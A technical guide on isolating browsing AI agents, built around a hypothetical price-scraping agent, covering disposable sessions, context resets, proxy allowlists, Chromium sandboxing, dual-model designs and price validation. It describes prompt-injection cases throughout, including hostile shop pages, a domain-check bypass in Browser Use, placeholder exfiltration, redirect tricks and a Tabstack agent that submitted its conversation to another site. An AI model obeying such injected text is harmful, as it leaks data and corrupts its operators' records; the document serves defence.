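| Process with a temporary profile | All of that, plus the browser's memory and everything else in the profile | The user account's files and environment variables, the operating system, the network |
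| Container | All of that, plus files and other programs inside the container | The host's kernel, any folders that the operator has connected, the network |
| MicroVM | All of that, plus the microVM's own kernel and memory | The physical machine and the software that runs the microVMs, any connected storage, the network |

If a page contains only hostile text, a new browser context removes nearly as much as a new microVM, because the attacker's traces in the browser are cookies and other site data. The heavier levels matter more when the attacker takes over the browser through a flaw in its code, or when a download or a command leaves files behind. None of the four levels clears the agent memory or the price table, or undoes a change in an online account.

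The boundary also has to enclose the tool that runs the agent's commands. If the browser runs in a container but the command tool runs on the operator's laptop, a hostile command will run on the laptop. Cundric's *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Infrastructure with AWS Bedrock AgentCore* describes how Browser Use, the company behind the agent of that name, isolates the agent itself. Each agent session gets its own microVM, which holds no credentials, and the agent connects from there to a browser that runs elsewhere. The company therefore has to dispose of both the agent's microVM and the browser.

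Browser Use's rule is that an agent should have "nothing worth stealing and nothing worth preserving", but the company preserves a 1 GB workspace for each session, which holds a small database that takes time to rebuild. The workspace survives when the microVM stops after 15 idle minutes or reaches its eight-hour limit. The system wipes it after 14 idle days or when the company installs a new version. If the price agent ran on such a system and used the same session number every night, its workspace would never be idle long enough to be wiped, and Monday's files would still be there on Tuesday. Using a new number for each run would give it an empty workspace.

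Operators can combine levels of reset. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also rents out browsers, suggests reusing a running browser to save start-up time and opening incognito contexts in it when a job needs a clean environment. The price agent could likewise start one new microVM each night and open a new context, which is quicker to start, for every shop.

### What common tools do by default

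Playwright has two tools for language models, and by default only one of them keeps logins and cookies between sessions. That tool, Playwright MCP, is a server that connects a model to the browser through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving tools to models. According to Playwright's *Profile & State*, it stores its profile on disk under a name that depends on the project folder, so different projects get different profiles. But if an operator runs jobs for several retailers from one folder, those jobs all share one profile.

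With the setting `--isolated`, Playwright MCP starts each session empty and writes nothing to disk. It discards the session's state only when the browser closes or the server restarts, so an agent that reads 200 pages in one isolated browser keeps its cookies from the first page to the last. The setting `--shared-browser-context` puts several connected programs into one browser context, according to Playwright, so two jobs that run in parallel share their logins.

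Playwright closes a headless browser, meaning one without a visible window, after the agent hasn't used it for an hour. But browsers have a visible window by default, and Playwright doesn't close those for inactivity unless configured to. An isolated browser on someone's desktop can therefore keep its state for days. When Playwright does close an idle browser, the agent's next command opens a new one without the old cookies, but the model still has its earlier context.

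Since February 2026, the command-line tool has kept its state only in memory unless the operator adds `--persistent`. NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.64* reproduces the release notes, which list clean sessions as the default. The commands in those notes belong to the command-line tool, though the "mcp" in the package's name makes this easy to miss.

AgentCore Browser runs each session in its own microVM, with separate memory and files. According to AWS's *Session management*, the service destroys the microVM and clears its memory when the session ends. Sessions are limited to 15 minutes by default and eight hours at most, which AWS's *Interact with web applications using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser* confirms. Under the default limit, a single session for all 200 pages would leave 4.5 seconds per page, too little for an agent that has to wait for a model at every step,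 so the operator would have to raise the limit or split the run. Ten-page sessions would leave 90 seconds per page under the same limit.

| Tool | Where the state is by default | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Playwright MCP | In a profile on disk | When someone deletes the profile |
| Playwright MCP with `--isolated` | In memory | When the browser closes or the server restarts |
| Playwright's command-line tool | In memory | When the browser closes |
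| AgentCore Browser | In a microVM | When the harness stops the session, or after 15 minutes |

Some information about a session remains after its microVM is destroyed. *Session management*, which AWS wrote while the service was still in preview, gives a 30-day retention period for "session data" but doesn't define the term. It may mean records about the session, since a sample reply in *Managing Browser Sessions* includes the name, settings and times of a session that has ended.

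Recordings keep much more. AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* describes an option that saves page content, clicks, form entries, console messages and network requests to the customer's own storage. The customer has to switch it on, and the description gives no end date for the files. After an attack on the price agent, the operator could use a recording to find the page that started it. But the recording also contains the hostile text, so if the operator later asks a model to read it and explain a failure, that model would also read the shop's instruction.

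AgentCore Browser can also save cookies and local storage in a profile and load them into later sessions. AWS writes that destroying the microVM eliminates any risk of data leaking between sessions. This can be true only of data that was stored nowhere else, which excludes saved profiles, recordings and the agent's notes.

### How many rows one hostile page can spoil

Short sessions limit how long a compromise lasts. To estimate by how much, suppose a run visits N = 200 pages and each page has a probability p = 0.005 of compromising it. Both values are illustrative, and p is much higher than searches of the public web suggest for a random page, since Khodayari and colleagues found known injections on only about eight pages per million.

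The model assumes that pages compromise the run independently of each other and that a compromise lasts until the harness discards both the browser and the context window. It also assumes that every record the agent writes in the meantime is affected, including the one from the hostile page.

Let q = 1 − p be the probability that a page does no harm, and k the number of pages per session. The record from the i-th page of a session is unaffected only if all of the first i pages were harmless, which has probability qⁱ. The expected number of affected records in one session is therefore

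(1 − q) + (1 − q²) + … + (1 − qᵏ) = k − q(1 − qᵏ)/(1 − q).

There are N/k sessions in a night, so the expected total is

(N/k) × [k − q(1 − qᵏ)/(1 − q)].

| Pages per session | Sessions per night | Expected affected records |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 74 |
| 100 | 2 | 43 |
| 50 | 4 | 24 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 40 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 200 | 1 |

The chance that at least one page compromises the run is 1 − q²⁰⁰, or about 63%, in every row of the table, because replacing the session doesn't change how likely a page is to fool the model. Replacement only stops the damage from spreading to later records.

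For short sessions, the expected number of affected records is close to Np(k + 1)/2, so halving the length of a session roughly halves the damage. Going from one session to 20 avoids about 69 affected records per night, but going from 20 to 200 avoids only another 4.4 and requires 180 more browsers. Even then, an average of one record is affected, because each hostile page spoils its own record.

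The relative gain is greater when attacks are rare. With p = 0.0001, using a single session results in an average of about 2 affected records per night, and using a new session for each page reduces that to 0.02, a factor of 100 instead of 74. But the absolute gain is only about two records a night, which may not justify much expense.

Short sessions also make a compromise harder to notice. With one session for the whole night, a compromise affects 117 records per affected night on average, and somebody will probably notice if many of them are wrong. With one session per page, the average is between one and two. A single false price among 200 is much easier to miss, so the operator needs better checks on individual rows.

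### Why the context window has to go too

If the harness opens a new browser after every ten pages but the model continues the same conversation, hostile text stays in the context window. The compromise then lasts until the end of the run, so k is 200 again and the expected number of affected records returns to 74. Using 20 browsers instead of one doesn't lower that number, though it still removes cookies and logins.

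This can easily happen by accident, for instance when Playwright MCP closes an idle browser in the middle of a run.

The harness should also discard the browser and the conversation at the same time. If it replaces the browser after page 10 but clears the conversation only after page 15, hostile text still in the conversation can lead the model to misuse the new browser, perhaps by logging it in to an attacker's account. The browser then stays logged in to that account after the conversation is cleared. The k in the formula is the number of pages between the times the harness discards everything together.

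If the harness loads a hostile hint from the agent's memory into every new session, the formula no longer gives an upper limit for the damage.

The assumption that a compromise always lasts is pessimistic in another way, because the harness has to drop or summarise old pages during a long run, and the hostile text may disappear with them. An attacker may also want to change only one rival's price and leave the other rows alone. For the same p, the real number for a single long session should therefore usually be below 74.

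### Where to end one session and start the next

The least realistic assumption for the price agent is that pages are independent, because pages from the same shop have the same owner. Suppose the list contains 40 shops with five pages each, and one shop's owner has put a working injection on all five of its pages. If the agent visits the shops in random order in a single session, the injection spoils that shop's five records and, on average, up to 97.5 records from later shops. With one session per shop, it spoils only the five, and using one session per page doesn't reduce that number.

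A new session for each shop is therefore a sensible starting point when the shops write their own pages. But a marketplace may have 200 listings from 200 sellers under one address, and a single session for the whole site would let one seller affect the records of all the others. There, the operator has a reason to use a new session for each listing or small group of listings. How often to replace the session depends on who could have written the text on the pages that share it.

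The rule that Trail of Bits proposes as a long-term solution also favours one session per shop. The agentic browser would keep a list of the origins whose content is in the conversation. The agent could send requests only to that origin if the list had one, and could send none if it had several, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model. A price agent with one long conversation would be blocked at the second shop. An agent that starts a new session for each shop could work under the rule, as long as each shop keeps its pages on a single origin.

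Some events call for a new session regardless of the count, such as a change of customer, a filter flagging a page, or an unexpected visit to an address outside the list.

### Start-up time, downloads and bot checks

Starting a browser usually takes a few seconds. At three seconds each, 40 sessions would add two minutes to the overnight run and 200 would add ten, which hardly matters. Opening a new context in a running browser takes only a small fraction of a second.

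Sessions take longer to set up when the job needs a login. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026) gives a set-up time of minutes per session when the agent has to log in, and tens of seconds when it reuses a saved login. At 20 seconds each, setting up 200 sessions one after another would take more than an hour.

Sessions can also run in parallel. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists default limits of 1,000 simultaneous browser sessions per account and 30 session starts per second, so the price agent could start all 200 within about seven seconds. The operator then pays for more machines at once, and a shop with many pages on the list may receive a burst of visits. Each session also needs its own context window, because if one conversation directs all 200 browsers, a hostile page in any of them can affect the rest.

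Providers can shorten the wait by preparing a machine in advance and copying it. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes this for AgentCore Runtime, the service that runs the agent's own code. Sessions start from a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine's state, and developers can load a headless browser into memory before AWS takes the snapshot. An operator who builds something similar has to take the snapshot before the browser opens any website, or every new session will start with the same cookies.

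A new session starts with an empty cache, so the browser downloads a shop's scripts, fonts and pictures again. If five pages of one shop share 2 MB of these files (again only an illustrative size), opening each page in a separate session downloads 10 MB, while using one session for all five downloads 2 MB. Over 200 pages, at five per shop, that is 400 MB instead of 80 MB. Using one session per shop avoids most of the repeated downloads. Keeping the session for the next shop would rarely save more, because current browsers largely keep separate caches for separate sites.

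The agent also has to repeat small chores in each new session, such as closing a cookie banner or choosing a country, and each chore takes at least one more call to the model. Enomoto and colleagues measured 6,720 tokens per step for accessibility snapshots. At that rate, one extra step per session adds about 1.3 million tokens a night with 200 sessions, or 270,000 with 40. But restarting also clears the context window, which saves tokens because the harness no longer resends old pages. If the harness keeps a long history, frequent restarts may well reduce the bill.

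Bot checks are harder to predict. Many sites try to detect programs, and a visitor without cookies or history can look more like one. After a visitor passes a check, the site often stores a cookie to avoid repeating it. That cookie is deleted when a disposable session ends, so the next session may face the same check. Playwright's command-line tool has a dashboard where a person can take over from an agent stuck on a check, but nobody is there at night. The price agent may therefore miss rows for the shops with the strictest checks.

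AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports proxy configuration* (2026) notes that rotating network addresses can also force repeated logins, and that a proxy, a server that passes on the browser's traffic, gives the sessions a stable address. However, a hostile shop can use that stable address to recognise the price agent without cookies and show the injection only to that visitor. Replacing the session clears the browser's data but doesn't remove any record of the agent that the shop keeps on its own server.

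The proxy's location also affects the data. AWS presents proxies as a way to check prices in different regions. An operator who uses disposable sessions should fix the location and currency explicitly for every session. The empty browser then helps with price collection, because the shop sees a new visitor every night and the agent's browsing history is less likely to influence the price it records.

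### Evidence that replacement works

None of the work discussed so far compares disposable and persistent sessions in a controlled test, with the same agent reading the same hostile pages under both conditions. Trail of Bits demonstrated attacks on browsers without isolation and argued for isolation based on how those attacks worked, but it did not report repeating them with isolation in place. AWS and Browser Use describe their own products. The figure of 74 against 5.4 follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence that real agents behave that way.

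Parts of the argument for disposable sessions need little testing, because a browser can't send a login cookie it doesn't have, and a service worker can't run from a deleted profile. Consistent with this, Shapira and colleagues found that attacks using the victim's accounts worked through the extension in the user's own browser but had nothing to exploit in a clean one. But they compared different products, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the session.

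The effect on later records within a run is less certain. A useful experiment would give one agent a list of honest pages with a single hostile page at a known position, then count the false records from the honest pages that follow. It would need four versions, in which the harness replaces only the browser, clears only the context window, does both, or does neither. Clearing the context window would probably provide most of the benefit against text-only attacks, because they often leave nothing in the browser. Replacing the browser would matter mainly for logins, stored site data and attacks on the browser itself.

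## What can still go wrong inside a disposable session, and what limits it?

Destroying a session doesn't undo what the agent did while the session was open. If a hostile shop got the price agent to open an address containing the operator's product list, the shop already has the list in its server log. A false price the harness exported stays in the table. A purchase needs a refund, and stolen keys work until somebody cancels them. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) lists session resets among the measures for limiting an attack that has already succeeded. The operator needs other controls for the minutes before the reset, and all of them have gaps.

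### Network rules outside the agent

If the browser can contact only a few sites, an attacker has fewer places to send data. Many harnesses have a setting for this, but a check inside the harness can fail. Mudryi and colleagues found a faulty check in the source code of Browser Use, an open-source agent. The operator could list approved domains in the `allowed_domains` setting, and the harness compared each address with the list before opening it.

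To find the domain, the code took the part of the address after "https://" and cut it off at the first colon, which normally comes before the port number. But a web address can also contain a user name and password, separated by a colon, before the host. An attacker could put an approved domain where the user name goes. The harness then let the request through, but the browser parsed the address correctly and connected to the real host, which in the researchers' example was a service on the agent's own computer.

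The flaw, CVE-2025-47241, affected every version up to 0.1.44. GCVE, a public database of software flaws, lists version 0.1.45 as the fix, and Mudryi and colleagues confirm that the flaw is gone from that version. They rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rated it 4.0 in its entry *CVE-2025-47241* (2025). The higher score makes sense for an operator who has no other network restriction.

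Mudryi and colleagues also built an attack on Browser Use's password protection. The model sees only placeholders, and the harness replaces them with the real values when it carries out the model's actions. A GitHub issue contained instructions for the agent to collect the placeholders and submit them on the researchers' site. This second finding has no CVE number, and the paper reports no fix. The price agent isn't exposed to this attack because it has no passwords.

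Redirects can also defeat a check inside the harness. *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes tests by Tencent's Xuanwu Lab on browsers that AI companies run on their own servers. One AI search product opened only approved sites, including a large search site whose result links redirect to other addresses. The product checked the first address, and the browser then followed the redirect to the researchers' server. Another product's screenshot tool opened only approved addresses, including those on the product's own domain. The researchers used the product's sharing feature to publish a page with hostile code on that domain, and the screenshot tool opened it.

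Playwright's *Configuration* warns that its own origin lists don't affect redirects and are no security boundary. They are still useful for catching accidents.

It is safer to put the rule in a separate program that neither the model nor the browser can change, usually a proxy and a firewall. Each request is handled as follows.

1. The firewall blocks all traffic from the session except connections to the proxy.
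2. The browser asks the proxy for a host, such as the shop's image server.
3. The proxy looks for the exact host name on the list for this session and refuses the request if the name is missing.
4. The proxy looks up the network address itself. If the address belongs to an internal network or to the cloud provider's key service, it refuses the request.
5. The proxy connects to the address that it has just checked.

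A redirect to another host triggers a new request, which goes through the same steps. The user name trick fails too, because the proxy receives the host the browser actually chose. Doing the lookup in the proxy also prevents DNS rebinding, an attack in which a host name points to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one a moment later. If the session has no DNS access of its own, a compromised agent can't leak data through lookups, as long as the list contains exact host names instead of whole domains.

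The firewall matters because a browser may bypass the proxy for some local addresses, and an attacker who has taken over the browser can ignore the proxy setting.

The main remaining risk is that the price agent leaks data to a hostile shop. The agent has to contact the shop, so the shop can always receive whatever the agent puts into an address on the shop's site. Because shops encrypt their traffic, the proxy normally sees the host name but not the rest of the address. The best protection is to give the agent little to leak, by clearing the context window between shops and keeping the list of rival shops out of the instruction.

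Strict lists also take work, because shop pages load files from dozens of other companies and the price sometimes comes from one of them. The operator can record which hosts a shop's page contacts, approve those the price depends on and block the rest, including most advertisers. A content network that serves many customers from one host name is harder to handle, because an attacker may be able to rent space there. If a shop's redesign breaks the list, the price agent returns no data for that shop until someone updates the list.

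### When the page attacks the browser

A browser runs the code of every page it opens and decodes the page's pictures, fonts and video. If the software that does this has a flaw, such as a memory-management bug, a hostile page may be able to make the browser run the attacker's own program. This attack doesn't involve the language model, so even a model that ignores every prompt injection can't prevent it.

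Li and Wang describe an attack in which a page first tests which features the browser supports. This reveals the browser's version even if the browser reports a false one. The attacker then looks up known flaws in that version and serves a page that exploits one of them. Three of the four products in the white paper's case studies ran Chrome 120, 121 or 122, which had publicly known flaws, and the researchers gained control of the server in all three.

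Chromium limits such attacks by splitting the browser into several processes. The renderer process, which handles a page's content, runs in a sandbox where the operating system denies it access to files and most other resources. It must request anything it needs from outside through the main browser process. Chromium's *Security for Agents*, a guide to reporting security flaws, distinguishes code that runs inside the renderer's sandbox from code that runs outside any sandbox. An attacker who can run code inside the renderer's sandbox normally needs another flaw to run code outside any sandbox.

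The sandbox in the screenshot product seems to have been on, since the researchers ran code in the browser but could not open a system file. They still reached the cloud provider's internal address for machine data, because the sandbox doesn't restrict which network addresses a page may contact, so network rules have to do that.

Many automated browsers run without Chrome's sandbox. The sandbox depends on Linux kernel features that container software often restricts, and Chrome then fails to start. Li and Wang report that many teams get around this by adding the `--no-sandbox` option.

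Playwright's defaults make it easy to overlook that Chromium's sandbox is off. Playwright's *BrowserType* lists "false" as the default for `chromiumSandbox`, the setting that turns the sandbox on when a program starts Chromium through the Playwright library. Playwright's *Docker* says that the ready-made container image runs browsers as root, the Linux user with full privileges, which disables the sandbox. It recommends the image only for testing and development, and advises against using it to visit untrusted websites. The documentation for version 1.57 repeats this warning. A guide to Playwright MCP, in a copy hosted by Mintlify, includes `--no-sandbox` in its example for a long-running container.

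For scraping, Playwright recommends an ordinary user account inside the container and a modified seccomp profile, which lists the requests that programs may make to the kernel. The modification lets Chromium create its sandbox, but it also gives every other program in the container access to more of the kernel. Some container platforms withhold this access because attackers have used it to break out of containers. An operator who relies only on containers therefore has to weaken the container's isolation slightly to get Chromium's sandbox.

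A microVM avoids most of this conflict. The browser gets the kernel functions it needs from the microVM's own kernel, and an attacker who breaks that kernel is still inside the microVM. To reach the host, the attacker needs another flaw in the software that runs microVMs, whereas in a container a flaw in the shared kernel may be enough. Neither a container nor a microVM protects the price table once an attacker controls the browser, because the attacker can then show the model any price.

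Any of these barriers may fail. Google reports that in early 2026 its AI tools found a sandbox escape flaw that had been in Chrome's code for more than 13 years. An attacker who already controlled the renderer could have used it to read local files. SecurityWeek reports that Google fixed 1,072 security flaws in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined.

Updates protect the operators who install them, but they also show attackers where the old versions are weak. Hacktron, a security company, tested whether a language model could write a working attack on the outdated version of Chromium built into the chat program Discord. Building the attack took about a week, 20 hours of human guidance and $2,283, according to VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*, though this is one researcher's account of one attempt. A shop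 owner who dislikes price comparison is unlikely to go to such trouble, but a criminal group that wants access to many companies' servers might.

A disposable session doesn't fix an outdated browser. Every new session starts from the same image, so it has the same browser flaws until the operator updates that image. Playwright ties each of its versions to a particular browser build, so the operator has to update the two together.

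The operator should also look for other browsers in the system. Li and Wang tried to submit their test address to one AI search product, which refused it. Three days later, a hidden indexing system at the same company visited the address with an old, unsandboxed browser. If the price agent's operator has a separate tool that makes thumbnails of product pages, that tool opens the same hostile pages and needs the same protection.

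### One model reads, another acts

An operator can also limit what the model can do after it has read a hostile page. In the dual-model pattern, which Zverev and colleagues credit to a 2023 proposal by Willison, one model reads untrusted text without access to tools, while a second model uses the tools but never receives the text. The second model uses labels to pass along values it hasn't read.

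For the price agent, the work on each page would go like this.

1. The harness opens the page and takes a snapshot.
2. The reading model receives the snapshot and a fixed set of questions. It has no record of other pages.
3. The harness checks that the reply fits a fixed format and discards it if not.
4. The harness writes the price and the stock to the table.
5. The acting model receives only the status from the reply and chooses the next step.

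The format might have four fields:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Status | Price found, choice needed, page blocked, or no price |
| Price | A number from 0.01 to 10,000 with two decimals |
| Currency | EUR, GBP or USD |
| Stock | In stock, out of stock, or unknown |

The format can't hold an instruction. The harness takes the product's name from the operator's own list, so no text from the page enters the table, and a model that reads the table the next morning won't see a seller's message. If the reading model tries to obey a request to email some files, nothing happens, because it can't send email and its reply doesn't fit the format.

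Suppose a headset costs €49.90, but a hostile review causes the reading model to report a price of €39.90. The model's reply contains "price found", 39.90, EUR and "in stock". Every field is valid, so the harness writes the false price to the table.

Zverev and colleagues measured a similar weakness in agents that act. They ran 56 attacks on simulated websites against UCM, a defence by Nikolić and colleagues in which the reading model can return only restricted values, such as whole numbers or items from a fixed list. The researchers let the attacker dictate the output of any model that had seen untrusted text, so the results show what the design allows, regardless of the model. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of the attacks still succeeded, because the acting model based its actions on false values.

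The same attacks never succeeded against SPIDES, the defence that Zverev and colleagues designed themselves. SPIDES tracks which values came from untrusted text and asks the user before such a value can influence an action in the user's account. It asked an average of 1.84 times per completed task, which makes it unsuitable for an agent that runs overnight with nobody there to answer. An attack also counted as successful only if it caused an unauthorised action or leaked private data, so a false price in the agent's final answer would not have counted.

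The pattern makes some pages harder to handle. When a shop shows its price only after the visitor chooses a size, the agent has to click a button that its acting model can't see. The reading model could return the button's reference number, but then a forged button could misdirect the click, as in the attacks by Choi and colleagues. This risk is probably acceptable for the price agent, since its session has no account or saved card and the network rules limit where a click can lead.

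When the 200 addresses are already known, little is left for the acting model to do, so the operator could replace it with ordinary code that works through the list. That would leave no second model for a false value to mislead. An agent that has to find the products itself would still need an acting model.

### Checking the prices

Since a false price can have the right format, the harness also needs to check whether it is plausible. A range check compares the new price pₜ with a reference price m and holds the row back if

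|pₜ − m| / m > r,

where r is the largest change that the operator accepts without a second look. With r = 0.3 and a reference of €49.90, the harness accepts everything from €34.93 to €64.87. It would hold back a price of €4.99 but accept the false €39.90.

How well this check works depends on the choice of reference price m. If m is yesterday's price, an attacker can lower the price by 25% every night and reach 32% of the original after four nights without triggering an alarm. If m is the median of the last 30 accepted prices, it doesn't move for the first two weeks of false prices, so the attacker can't get more than 30% below it in that time. A smaller r catches more false prices but also holds back more real discounts. During a big sale, the harness may hold back half the table when the operator most wants the prices.

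Held rows therefore need a second check. The harness can reopen the page in a new session with a different model. This will catch random mistakes, but a convincing false review may mislead both models, since they read the same text.

Another check is to search for the reported number in the page's text. Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* describes a similar rule for its agents, which must be able to trace every value they return to a page, a tool result or the user's task. For the price agent, ordinary code can do the search, allowing for different ways of writing a number. This would catch most of the random numbers that agents return when they follow the most common injection on the web. But if a reviewer writes a false price on the page, such as "now €39.90", the search will find it and the price will pass the check.

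To catch the reviewer's tampering, the harness needs a source the reviewer can't edit. Many shops also publish the price in machine-readable form for search engines, and a short program can read it without a model. Some shops offer a product feed as well. If the model reports €39.90 and the shop's data gives €49.90, the harness should hold the row. Shops don't always keep this data up to date, so a mismatch doesn't prove an attack.

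The shop owner controls both sources and can falsify both. If the shop shows the false price to everyone, the agent has recorded the public price correctly, even if the checkout price is different. If the shop shows it only to the agent, a visit from another network address with an ordinary browser may reveal the difference. Other shops' prices for the same product are weaker evidence, because the job is to find real price differences between shops.

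Finally, a person can compare a few rows with the live pages each morning. If one of 200 rows has a false price, checking 10 random rows gives a 5% chance of finding it. If 20 rows are false, the chance of finding at least one is about 66%. Spot checks are therefore good for noticing a broad failure, but the automatic checks have to catch single false prices.

### Marking page text, and Tabstack's repair

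Marking page text as untrusted is the easiest of these measures to implement, because the harness only has to put tags around the text. Developers now add to this marking, as Mozilla did in a recent fix.

Mozilla's Tabstack is a cloud service that runs browsing agents for other companies' software. In a test described in Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, researchers asked a Tabstack agent to summarise a page containing invisible instructions. The agent entered its conversation with the user into a form on another site and submitted it. Its reasoning log shows that it mistook these steps for part of the summary task. Brave reported the problem on 13 May 2026. Mozilla deployed a fix by 1 June, and Brave confirmed that it worked.

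Mozilla now puts tags around text from the web, adds a warning to each block and repeats the warning in the system prompt. It calls this boundary structural because the harness adds the tags every time. But a model can still ignore the tags, as models did when Nasr and colleagues tested a similar method called spotlighting. Brave argues that current language models can't fully solve prompt injection.

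In addition to the tags, Mozilla built a firewall for web forms that doesn't depend on the wording of the page, because its engineers assumed that injected text would sometimes fool the model. The agent may fill in search boxes, date pickers and similar controls, but it needs permission to fill in free text or sensitive fields. It can't submit a form containing data that nobody approved. When it submits a search, the data must go to the same host as the current page. A customer can exempt trusted sites for a particular request. The model doesn't see the advice on how to lift a block, so a hostile page can't use the model to persuade the user to lift one.

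Neither company published success rates from before and after the repair, so it is unclear how much the tags contribute or how well the firewall would work against attackers who study it.

The firewall would give the price agent only limited protection. Mozilla treats a start address from the customer as consent to interact with that site. The price agent's operator supplies the addresses of all the shops, so a hostile shop might count as a site the operator has approved. The firewall also deals with forms, and Mozilla describes no check on data that an agent puts into a web address. Tags are still worth using because they take little effort and stop many of the crude injections found on real pages, but they don't justify removing another control.

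### A configuration for the price agent

The following set-up is for public shop pages and has no login. The names in code style are Playwright MCP settings, except `acceptDownloads`, which is a Playwright library option that goes in the configuration file. The numbers are starting points.

| Setting | Reason |
|---|---|
| A new microVM for each shop, with a limit of 15 minutes | One shop's pages can't affect another shop's rows, and anything an attacker installs disappears with the microVM |
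| The harness, the model's API key and the price table outside the microVM | An attacker who takes over the browser finds no key and can't change earlier rows |
| A firewall that permits only the proxy, plus `--proxy-server` | The browser can reach the hosts on the list for this shop, and no internal addresses |
| A new image whenever Chrome's developers release security fixes | Each session otherwise starts with the same old flaws |
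| `--sandbox`, with the browser running under an ordinary user account | A flaw in the renderer alone doesn't give access to the rest of the microVM |
| `--isolated`, with a prepared cookie file for the currency | The browser starts without old logins but shows prices in euros |
| `--block-service-workers` | Price pages rarely need them, and they could alter later pages in the same session |
| `acceptDownloads` off, no extra permissions, and no `--allow-unrestricted-file-access` | The job needs no files, camera or location |
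| A reading model without tools and with a new context window for each page | Text from one page can't influence the next, and the model has no other shop's data to leak |
| Four fixed output fields, with product names from the operator's list | Instructions can't enter the table |
| Tags around page text | They stop some simple injections at almost no cost |
| A search for the price on the page, a comparison with the shop's machine-readable price, and a range check of 30% around the 30-day median | They catch invented prices, some false reviews and large jumps |
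| `--timeout-navigation` at 30 seconds and at most 20 model calls per page | A page that never finishes loading can't use up the night or the budget |

If it is too expensive to start a new microVM for each shop, or for each listing on a marketplace, the operator can use one microVM a night and start a new browser process each time. An attacker who breaks out of the browser could then affect the scraping of later shops, and the proxy would have to change its list between shops.

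Some shops put the price in the page's HTML, so it appears even without scripts. For these shops, the operator can turn off JavaScript with Playwright's `javaScriptEnabled` setting, which removes the part of the browser that Li and Wang attacked most often. The browser itself has to block the scripts. One product in their tests instead deleted script tags from pages, so Li and Wang could still run their code through an image's error handler.

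The proxy's log should be stored outside the microVM, because it may be the only record of what a compromised browser tried to contact. Connections that stay within the microVM don't pass through the firewall, so nothing else with private data should run there.

Before the first real run, the operator should test these rules from inside a session by trying to open an unlisted site, an address on the office network and a local file. All three attempts should fail, and the first two should appear in the proxy or firewall log. Repeating the test after each update is worthwhile because a new version can change a default without anyone noticing.

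## What if the task needs a login?

Suppose a retailer that uses the price agent also wants to track its negotiated prices at a wholesaler whose site shows them only to logged-in customers. In an empty session, the agent sees only a login page. If the operator loads saved login cookies, the agent sees the prices, but it can also do everything else the account permits, such as place orders or read old invoices. Hostile text can then exploit that access, as in the cross-site leak that Trail of Bits demonstrated.

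Splitting the job avoids part of the conflict. The public shops stay in empty sessions, and the wholesaler gets a separate, logged-in session with its own context window. Text from a hostile shop is then never in the context window while the browser is logged in. The harness has to merge the results, which takes a little extra work. But the split doesn't help if the hostile text is on the wholesaler's own site, for example in a supplier's product description.

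### Three ways to give a session a login

The operator can have the harness log in each time, load a saved state file into an isolated session, or use a stored profile.

| Method | What the operator keeps between runs | Whether changes in the browser reach the next run | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh login | The password | No | Slow, and may need a person for a phone code |
| State file in an isolated session | A file that works like a password until the login expires | No, unless something saves a new file | Someone has to renew the file |
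| Stored profile | The same login data, in a profile | Only after a save, or always, depending on the tool | One bad save affects every later session |

Logging in anew for each session leaves the least data behind, but frequent logins can look suspicious and lead the site to lock the account. The harness should also log out before it closes the browser, because closing the browser deletes only that browser's copy of the session cookie. The site's server may still accept a copy an attacker has made.

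Playwright's *Storage & Authentication* describes how to log in once and reuse the result. With Playwright MCP and the wholesaler, this would work as follows.

1. The operator opens an empty browser, logs in to the wholesaler's site and visits nothing else.
2. Playwright saves the browser's state to a file.
3. Each night, the harness starts a session with `--isolated` and loads the file with `--storage-state`.
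4. When the session ends, Playwright discards its state, and the file stays as it was.

The saved login file should come from an empty browser because one from the operator's everyday browser could contain all of their logins. The file can hold more than cookies because, according to Playwright, a site may also keep a login in local storage, IndexedDB or a passkey (a cryptographic key that replaces a password). Anyone who copies the file can probably use the account without the password or the phone code.

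A state file also stops working quickly on some sites. If the wholesaler replaces its login cookie during each visit, the copy in the file may be invalid after one night. Logging out at the end of a session can also invalidate the copy, so the operator may have to choose between ending the login on the server and keeping the file reusable.

Playwright MCP also has optional storage tools that let the model save and load state files itself. A compromised agent with these tools might save a state that includes a login to an attacker's account, perhaps under the prepared file's name. The price agent doesn't need these tools, because the harness can load the prepared file at start-up without them.

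### Loading a profile and saving to it

AgentCore Browser has offered stored profiles since February 2026. According to AWS's *Using browser profiles*, a session loads the profile when it starts, and the profile changes only if something explicitly calls the save operation. A save overwrites the previous data. An attacker's login carries over to the next session if the harness saves after every run, but disappears when the session ends if the harness never saves.

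The AWS announcement calls these two kinds of use persistent and read-only. "Read-only" applies to the profile and doesn't limit what the agent can do on the website. The agent can still order 500 headsets, and the order will stay on the wholesaler's server.

AWS has separate permissions for starting a session and saving its profile, but the sample policy in the documentation grants both. A safer setup lets the nightly harness only start sessions and leaves saving the profile to a small login job that opens no other pages. When the cookies expire, though, the price agent gets no wholesaler prices until the login job runs again.

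Several sessions can load the same profile at once, and changes in one browser don't appear in the others, but they all share one account on the wholesaler's server. If one agent changes the delivery country, the others may record different prices. Playwright advises developers to use different accounts when parallel tests change settings on the server, and the same advice applies to scraping agents. Repairing a profile has no effect on sessions that are already running. After an attack, the operator has to stop those sessions and get the wholesaler to cancel the old login.

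Playwright MCP's default profile saves changes automatically. Only one browser can use it at a time, so it doesn't work for parallel sessions.

### An account made for the job

Whichever method the operator chooses, an attacker who gains control of the account can do only what its permissions allow. The retailer could ask the wholesaler for a second account that can view prices but can't place orders, change the address or see invoices. The wholesaler's server enforces these limits, so they hold even if an attacker controls both the model and the browser.

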